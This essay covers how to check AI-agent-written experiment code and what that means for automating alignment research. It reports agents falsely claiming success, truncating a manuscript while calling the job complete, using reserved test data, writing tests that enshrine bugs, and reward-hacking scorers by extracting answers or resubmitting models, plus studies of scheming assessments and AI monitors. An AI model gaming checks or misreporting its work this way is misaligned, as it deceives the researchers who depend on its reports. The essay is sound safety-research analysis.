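A negative control is a run in which the effect should disappear. One kind shuffles the labels. The 400 replies and their scores stay the same, but the computer randomly picks which 200 count as "with the instruction". The two groups now differ only by chance, so nearly all shuffles should give a difference within about 10 points of zero. If repeated shuffles still give +15, the analysis code is creating the effect, perhaps by reading the wrong column.

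Shuffling would not have exposed the empty replies, because it spreads them over both groups and the false effect vanishes just as a real one would. A better test would replace the safety instruction with a placebo, an irrelevant instruction of the same length, such as rules for formatting dates. If long prompts cause empty replies, the placebo group will have them too, and its refusal rate will also seem to rise.

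When an experiment trains a model, the result of a shuffle test depends on when the researcher shuffles the labels. The earlier detector of deceptive replies had paraphrases of the same examples in its training and test data. Suppose half of the original examples are deceptive, and the researcher shuffles their labels before the program makes the paraphrases. Accuracy should fall to about 50%, because the labels are now random. But the detector can memorise an example's label and recognise its paraphrase in the test data, so accuracy stays high and reveals the leakage. If the researcher shuffles after the paraphrasing, each paraphrase gets its own random label, so accuracy falls to 50% and the leakage stays hidden. An assistant told only to "run a shuffle test" might shuffle at either point.

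### Reproducing a published baseline

Before testing anything new, a researcher can run the script on a model and test set with a published result. If a paper reports a refusal rate of 40% and the script gives 43%, the difference could easily be chance. If the script gives 10%, it probably has a bug, such as a missing chat template or a scorer that recognises too few refusals.

The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack describes a similar comparison in The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding*. He asked Claude Code to rewrite a standard brain-imaging tool to run faster on a Mac's graphics processor. Claude claimed that the new program used the processor, but quick tests showed that it didn't and that it was much slower than the original. After several hours of debugging, Claude concluded that the algorithm wouldn't work on that hardware.

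Agents can also get the baseline wrong. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes autonomous research projects in which the baselines ran with different settings from the plan. In one project, a mistake in the baseline led the agent to abandon the main idea. A badly built baseline can also make a useless new method look good. Comparing the baseline's score with its published score can expose both problems.

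A mismatch doesn't always mean a bug. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked Claude Code and Codex to recreate 72 published estimates from a study of immigration and support for social policy. Both agents matched the estimates when they had the original code. With only the published methods and results, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% exactly and Codex 39%, although both usually got the direction and statistical significance right. The published methods left out details such as how to treat 999,996, a code for "no answer" in the income data.

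Even an exact match doesn't rule out bugs, because a rerun repeats any bug in the original code, and a baseline doesn't test code that the researcher adds later.

### Reading raw outputs

Anyone who can use a spreadsheet can read raw outputs. Each row should show the exact text sent to the model, the full reply and the score. The researcher picks rows at random from each arm of the experiment and judges each reply before looking at its score. Reading only the first few rows can miss failures, which often cluster, for example after a service starts rejecting calls.

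If a fault affects a share f of the outputs, the chance that n random rows all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of rows needed to see at least one case with 95% probability:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

| Share of outputs affected | Rows to read |
|---|---|
| 68% (the data problem in the Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty experiment) | 3 |
| 30% (the empty replies in the treated arm) | 9 |
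| 15% | 19 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The number of replies to check depends on the size of the claimed effect. A scoring fault in one arm can't change that arm's rate by more than the share of replies it affects. To create an entire 15-point effect, the fault must affect at least 15% of the arm's replies, so checking 19 random replies from each arm would probably reveal it. A 5-point effect would require checking 59 from each.

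The formula assumes that the reader recognises the fault in every affected reply. If they notice it in only half of them, finding a fault that affects 5% of replies takes 119 rows instead of 59. Reading rows also can't reveal a mistake made after scoring, such as a wrong denominator. Nor can it reveal data leakage, because a leaked example looks like any other.

Simple comparisons between columns of results can expose silent bugs. One of Shin and colleagues' scripts replayed recorded games to study the effect of delays. It put accuracy at about 99%, although the players had hit only 81% to 88% of their shots in the recordings. In 124 of 150 replays, the player had more kills than shots. The script kept the fire button pressed between decisions but counted shots only when the player made a new decision. The script's self-test couldn't find this fault because it compared the script with a program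 that followed the same rule for held buttons.

Duplicate results are another warning sign. Shin and colleagues ran the scripted player from 200 random starting points and got only 103 different games, one of which appeared 98 times. Treating these as 200 independent games would have made the results look more certain than they were. In a safety experiment, sorting the column of replies alphabetically would put identical ones next to each other.

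### Fixing the analysis before seeing the results

Writing down the analysis in advance makes it harder to choose whichever version looks best. For the refusal experiment, the author could specify how large a rise in refusals would count as success, and commit to rerunning failed calls and stopping if more than 2% of replies in either arm are empty.

A separate part of Alizadeh and colleagues' study shows why the plan should include a rule for reaching the conclusion. Claude Code and Codex each carried out a full analysis 20 times to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using the same data that 73 human teams had already analysed for this question. In 2 of 20 runs with neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded that the hypothesis was supported. When told to explore alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in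 18 of 20 runs, although its estimates barely changed. The same change in instructions raised Codex's count only from 3 to 5.

Under the second instruction, 12 of Claude Code's 20 plans had no rule for deciding what counted as support, and at least 10 of those 12 runs found support. A newcomer who asks an agent to "find evidence that the safety instruction works" gives a similar instruction. If the newcomer chooses the rule beforehand, the agent has less room to choose a favourable conclusion.

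An agent can also ignore a written rule. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Safeguards Have to Run*, describes having an agent develop software that recognises songs in live recordings. The agent's report showed a clean separation of training and test data, but the code had split pairs of recordings, so the same performance could appear in both sets. A later plan reserved 25 recordings for a final test, but the agent used 22 of them while still developing the method. Meiklejohn concludes that the software must enforce such rules by stopping any run that breaks them. A non-expert can enforce the rule about reserved test data by keeping the test file where the agent can't reach it.

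AI agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, helped Shin and colleagues design their experiments and wrote the scripts. Before each experiment, the team froze a plan with numerical criteria and computed its SHA-256 hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash proves that the plan came first only if someone else holds a dated copy. The team ran every analysis script on positive and negative controls before using it on the results, and a program compared every number in the paper with the logged data.

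The team reports that its checks caught two errors. The first was in a statistic for how often the small model chose the same action as the scripted player, which included decisions made without ammunition, when choosing to fire makes no difference. Agreement was 69.7% in the pilot and 88.8% in a larger sample that excluded those decisions. The second error came from an agent asked to typeset the manuscript. It cut the text from 7,545 words to about 1,100 and reported that the job was complete. A word count revealed the missing text.

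The advance plan was especially useful for the faulty replay script. It required at least 90% of the replays to match the recordings exactly before anyone could treat them as evidence about the real games. None of the 150 matched, so the team didn't. This is one team's account of its own work, and readers can't tell from it how many errors the checks missed. Because of a third-party service's terms, the team also withheld the results of two studies it had promised to report.

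### Tests written by the agent that wrote the code

Coding agents often write tests for their own code and report that all of them pass. If an agent writes a scorer that wrongly counts an empty reply as a refusal, it may also write a test that requires this behavior, and the faulty scorer will pass.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this problem with five models and short programs that contained known faults. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone. Asking the model to reason step by step about the code didn't remove the disadvantage. The tests ran about 95% or more of the lines in both cases, so high coverage (the share of code that the tests run) is weak evidence that tests will catch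 faults.

The percentages would probably be higher for stronger models and more obvious bugs. Most of the five models were small, and Konstantinou and colleagues excluded the bugs that were easiest to detect.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, found the same tendency in real Java bugs. One function was supposed to treat identical pieces of text as equal even if they were stored in different formats, but it reported them as different. A model that saw the code wrote a test requiring that wrong answer. Adding a description of the intended behaviour didn't help much unless the researchers also removed the code.

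Agents may also weaken a test to make it pass. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) warns of "paper tests", which use invented data or dummy functions and never check the real calculation. It recommends specifying the tests before writing the code. A newcomer can write the expected results by hand, store them where the agent can't edit them, and start a new session with only the plan to ask for more test cases.

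### Writing the experiment twice

Another check is to have another person or agent write the program from the same plan and compare the results. If the two versions disagree, at least one is wrong or the plan is ambiguous. Agreement is reassuring only if the two programmers tend to make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. If their 27 programs had done so, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot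 the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blame a poor grasp of geometry, not the specification, and caution that their result may not apply to other problems.

The agents in Ron and colleagues' experiment also made the same mistakes. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. Twenty-one of the 48 programs failed at least once, and 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these faulty programs (58%) failed on exactly the same inputs. Using two different agent tools helped only a little, since 55% of pairs from different tools failed identically, compared with 65% of pairs from the same tool.

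Extra versions can still be worthwhile. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. Most of the benefit came from outvoting a few bad programs.

In a safety experiment, a second agent could write another scorer without seeing the first. The researcher would run both on all 400 replies and read every reply that the two score differently. This would catch a bug in one scorer, but not a misunderstanding both agents share or a mistake in the plan.

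Alizadeh and colleagues measured how similar two analyses were by the share of all their choices that appeared in both. The median was 0.70 for two Codex analyses, 0.55 for one by Codex and one by Claude Code, and about 0.45 for two by Claude Code or two by human teams. A second Codex analysis may therefore be a weaker check on a first Codex analysis than one by Claude Code. But the study covered only one research question, and agents that choose similar methods don't necessarily make the same coding errors.

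### Automated scanning and AI review

Researchers can also scan code for known types of mistake. Samsonau's scicode-lint uses a small language model on the user's own computer to answer 66 fixed questions about each file, such as whether the program used test data when preparing the training data. In the results below, precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of real bugs that the tool finds.

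| Code scanned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Short AI-written scripts with planted bugs | 58% | 85% |
| Notebooks checked by people, for leakage while preparing data | 65% | 100% |
| The same notebooks, for repeated use of test data | 80% | 18% |
| Code from papers used to improve the tool | 62% | Not measured |
| Code from other papers | 54% | Not measured |

About four in ten warnings were therefore wrong. In the papers used to improve the tool, another AI model rated only 5 of the 21 warnings in the most serious category as correct. The tool also missed all the overlap leakage in the notebooks. In this type of leakage, training and test data share examples, as happened with the paraphrases in the deception detector. The tool's questions cover topics such as training, numerical errors and random seeds, so it probably wouldn't detect a scorer that counts empty replies as refusals.

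A general AI reviewer can look for a wider range of faults. Like an agent that writes tests, it should work in a new session. A newcomer who can't judge a warning from the reviewer can often turn that warning into one of the tests above, for example by giving the scorer four empty replies and checking its output.

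## What follows for automated alignment research

Alignment research is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. AI companies expect agents to do a growing share of it. As the agents improve, the researchers who supervise them may become responsible for work they can't fully check, as non-experts are now.

### The plan to automate the research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith gives the main reason for automating this research. It could take a huge amount of difficult work to learn how to safely build AI that is far more capable than people. There may be little time for that work, and human researchers are slow and scarce.

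Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said in the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that he expected AI to take over one type of task after another, while people concentrated on whatever was left. To get the full benefit, AI would have to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If people did only 1% of the work, the same staff could in principle produce 100 times as much.

Research coding is already largely automated. In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude Code was writing almost all of the research code, whereas a year earlier people had mostly written it by hand. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and wants it to work on alignment too.

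People still choose OpenAI's research priorities, decide which results to pursue, and keep the agents on course. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Such interventions depend on someone noticing that the agent has gone wrong.

### How far the comparison with non-experts goes

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from UK AISI, proposes using non-experts to study this future problem, on tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't. The expert's verdict serves as the correct answer. In one proposed study, non-experts would work with an agent on a research problem solved too recently for the agent to know the result. The organisers would vary how the teams work and review, and measure how often they reach the right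 answer. This would come close to the missing trial of whether newcomers' research conclusions are correct.

The comparison holds best for what the supervisor can see of the work. A newcomer and an expert supervising a more capable agent both depend on the agent's account of what it did. They can run tests with known answers, but they cannot confirm that a long program is correct by reading it.

The comparison between newcomers and AI agents also fails in other ways, some of which make the problem harder for automated research. Somebody else could usually recognise a newcomer's mistake, as Sutter's collaborator did ten minutes into a talk. If agents' research goes beyond what any human can follow, no human collaborator will be able to do this. A false result in a newcomer's post may also do little harm before someone corrects it, while a false safety result from agents could lead a company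 to release a dangerous model.

Other differences favour the companies. Their researchers can read code today, and the companies have the money to build monitoring systems, so error rates measured in beginners probably overstate the companies' current risk. The researchers may also keep some of their advantage after agents become better programmers than they are. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is rapidly automating technical work, and that the main bottleneck is now turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. An experienced supervisor may be good at this even without understanding the code, while a newcomer often lacks both skills.

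### How research could go wrong without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues start from a plan in which each generation of AI helps to check the next. People and copies of the current agent study its successor and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the agent after it.

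Their first premise is that such an assessment requires judgement. They divide research tasks into crisp ones, where experts reliably agree on what counts as correct, and fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, few people could define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but almost anyone can check whether it does. Others are hard to supervise because people's judgement about them is systematically wrong.

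Deciding what an honesty test shows about a much stronger model may be one of these tasks. Researchers can't safely give that model a chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as tests on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal.

The second premise is that training passes people's misjudgements on to the agents. An agent trained on human approval learns to produce work that people approve of, including work with errors they don't notice. The result can be a convincing but false safety assessment, even if no agent is trying to sabotage anything. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly attributes misbehaviour in today's models mainly to the way training grades work that is hard to check, rather than to an intent to sabotage.

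Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that current models already make such errors. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. These rates come from older models on impossible tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often a current agent would cheat or falsely report success in an ordinary experiment.

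Human researchers make undetected errors too, so the argument needs a third premise, that reviewers will find agents' errors harder to spot. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons:

| Reason | Why reviewers might miss more errors |
|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training favours work that looks right, so the remaining errors tend to be ones people overlook |
| Alien mistakes | Agents make errors that a human colleague wouldn't, so reviewers don't look for them |
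| Correlated research | Agents with the same training and weights may all make the same error |
| Volume | Reviewers have to hurry, and connections between studies are harder to see |
| Arguments beyond human understanding | Nobody can check the reasoning |

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. OpenAI's figures show that the volume is already large, and coding agents that wrote the same program separately often failed on the same inputs. As an example of an alien mistake, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. An agent in *Into the Unknown* made a similarly odd mistake when it turned a running time of 1.57 seconds into a 1.57-fold increase. But once people know about a type of error, they can often write a program to search for it. The effect of optimisation pressure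 is plausible, but no study described here has compared how often reviewers miss naturally occurring human and AI errors in alignment research. Arguments that no human can follow are still only a prediction.

The last premise is that alignment researchers can't rely on later events to correct their mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea, and the delay did no great harm. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, a developer may release a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a UK AISI researcher, calls tasks with this risk "unsafe to verify". It adds that alignment research may therefore take longer to automate than research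 that makes AI more capable.

This premise is weaker for current models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test alignment methods on models less capable than people, and that these models' misbehaviour is often easy to catch. As long as people examine the important results, they can notice a recurring error and change the agents' instructions. The danger is greatest when a new model is so much more capable than the last that experience with earlier models no longer applies.

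### The dispute over experiment code

Bowkis and colleagues list "writing code for an experiment" as a crisp task, alongside proving a mathematical result. If they are right, people can hand the coding to AI fairly safely and focus on interpreting the results.

The case against this classification is that a new experiment has no program to mark every answer, which is what makes programming-contest code crisp. The experiment's specification is also incomplete, because researchers discover some requirements only when they see the data. They may find, for example, that one group is much larger than another. Automated tests often confirm that data passes through the program without checking whether the scorer handles unusual replies correctly. On this view, people have to understand the important code themselves until automated checks have proved reliable.

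Bowkis and colleagues concede part of this, noting that tasks that appear crisp contain many judgement calls about details. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from conflating how hard an error is to find with whether experts agree it is an error once they see it. The scorer that rejects "Yes." because of the full stop gives no error message, so the mistake is hard to find, but nobody would defend it. In other cases experts disagree even with the line in front of them, as Fluri and colleagues and the team behind the RLHF paper did over the missing story text.

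Experiment code is therefore less crisp than Bowkis and colleagues' example suggests. This strengthens their conclusion, because undetected errors could enter at the first stage of automation, when people still make all the obviously difficult judgements.

Human review is most worthwhile for the code that selects the data and scores the replies, where a small mistake can reverse a conclusion. If OpenAI's researchers tried to understand every line from agents that work three times as many hours as they do, they would lose much of the speed they had gained. Understanding the code also isn't enough by itself, as Sutter's error showed. Known-answer tests can cover more of the program with less effort.

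As researchers keep running and improving the code, they will discover only the errors that affect something they measure. If the scorer is wrong, an agent that repeatedly revises its method to raise its score will be optimizing for something the researchers didn't intend to measure.

### Reward hacks that nobody predicted

Some alignment problems do come with a number to improve. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave one to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The problem was how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, which resembles people supervising an AI smarter than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

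performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

For example, if the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data they hadn't used to develop it, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the other leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they didn't apply it well enough.

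The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. On the coding data, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

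Wen and colleagues are specialists who had tried to make the test hard to cheat. A newcomer setting up a similar project would be less likely to recognise a hack and might publish it as a new alignment method.

### Ten measurable failures and a stricter test

In August 2026 two members of the same group took part in a broader study with more safeguards, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The study covered ten known problems, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small open-weight models. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

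Three to five benchmarks measured progress on each problem. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the remaining gap to a perfect result that it closed, so raising a result from 60% to 80% scored 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and then takes a root. A method that made no progress on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

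Several safeguards address faults described earlier:

- **Hidden test data.** The agents never saw the test examples. One further benchmark was hidden from them completely, in files that only a separate evaluation program could open.
- **A description fixed in advance.** Before training, each agent wrote a short paper on its method without any results. The software froze the text, so the agent couldn't change its explanation to suit the outcome.
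- **A comparison of description and code.** One AI monitor looked for forbidden data and shortcuts in the code. Another rejected any method whose code differed materially from its description. If an agent edited the code after approval, it had to apply again.
- **A search for cheating afterwards.** AI monitors read the full records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning.

The search found cheating in 39 attempts (2.4%), which Chen and colleagues excluded. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Others copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan, and some did more than one of these. None of the 39 became a reported method. The true rate could be higher. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposed the methods, approved them and confirmed the suspected cheating, so it may have missed tricks that it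 didn't recognise as wrong. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

For all ten problems, the top method did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better in almost all tests in which another AI invented new situations and held a conversation with the model.

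Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while each group of agents chose its best method from about 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check for lost abilities. The researchers might have fixed some of these failures with a second try.

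That check was also fairly loose. In practice, it rejected a method only if the model's score on mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop could be chance, but if training had no effect, ten independent scores would all fall only about once in 1,000 times. The ten scores aren't fully independent, because some of the methods started from the same model, but a real loss of ability is likely.

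### What the agents still needed from people

Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 454* that the only meaningful role a human played in Wen and colleagues' study was proposing research directions. Chen and colleagues tested that role by starting 30 runs from human ideas and 30 from the agents' own, and found no clear difference. This is encouraging for newcomers because it suggests that a lack of original ideas may matter less than it used to.

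But people had also chosen and checked the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model replies from each benchmark before accepting it. If they picked the examples at random, they had a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affected 11% of the examples, but only a 22% chance of seeing one that affected 1%.

The choice of benchmarks also greatly affected the outcome. When agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), their winning method closed 71% of the distance to a perfect score. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, it closed 2% on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%). A newcomer who used only the first benchmark would have had correct code and a real improvement in the score, but would have drawn a false conclusion about prompt injection.

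A longer project with a larger model, GLM-4-32B, showed why it helps to know how a test can mislead. Its highest-scoring method scored more than twice as high as the eventual winner, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had expected this shortcut and added a rule against it before they began. Without the rule, the agents would have presented the model that refused more harmless requests as the safer one.

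An earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, contrasted its approach with the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, saying that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a method worked. The later version, whose title omits "reliably", refers instead to benchmarks specified in advance. This wording is more accurate because fallible people decided what the benchmarks should measure.

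Chen and colleagues limit their claims to problems that people can already measure. They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and they warn that their methods may damage abilities they didn't measure. Their results are good evidence that agents can do useful alignment work when experts build the test, but don't address Bowkis and colleagues' concern about problems for which nobody yet knows how to build a test.

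The study included a small trial of one AI generation aligning the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. Because Sonnet 5 used that audit to choose the training data, the 65% may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

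### When many studies share one error

A safety assessment combines many studies, so its reliability depends on whether they tend to be invalid at the same time. Suppose five studies each report that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being invalid. If their failures are independent, all five are invalid in 1 in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). Suppose instead that all five use the same scoring library, which has a 5% chance of containing an error that invalidates every study. All five are then invalid in at least 1 in 20 cases, which is at least 5,000 times as often.

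Checking each study's reliability separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because each can still have a 10% chance of being invalid, with half of that risk coming from the library. The chance that at least one of the five is invalid even falls, from 41% to about 28%, because the studies now tend to fail together.

The difference appears when someone combines the results. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that the model is dangerous. For simplicity, assume that valid studies are always right and invalid ones always report that the model is safe. After five reassuring studies, the probability that the model is dangerous is about 1 in 100,000 if the studies are independent, but about 1 in 21 if they share the library. Five more studies with the same library would barely reduce the second figure.

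Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem in ideas rather than code. Ten papers may all find that an agent isn't scheming, but if they all rely on one theory of how agents behave, they may all be wrong for the same reason. Reviewers can also share a bias. Some links between studies, such as a common technique, are easy to see, but others may remain unknown until the studies fail.

Automated research may create more of these links. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. A flaw in this approach would have affected nearly all of them, though sharing an approach doesn't mean they shared an error. The agents also posted their code for one another to extend, which could spread a bug. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in a single trial, the agents' score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, so keeping agents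 apart may slow them down.

A shared library has advantages too. More people use it, so they are more likely to find its errors, and one correction fixes every study that is rerun. If the extra attention cut the chance of a serious error in the library from 5% to 0.5%, all five studies would fail together about once in 200 cases.

Using a second library can help more. If three of the studies use one library and two use another, and each library has an independent 5% chance of a serious error that invalidates the studies using it, all five are invalid once in 400 cases. This calculation does not hold if the same agent writes both libraries and misunderstands the task the same way both times. Before counting studies as separate evidence, a developer therefore needs to know which scorer, dataset and theory each one used, and which AI model wrote its code.
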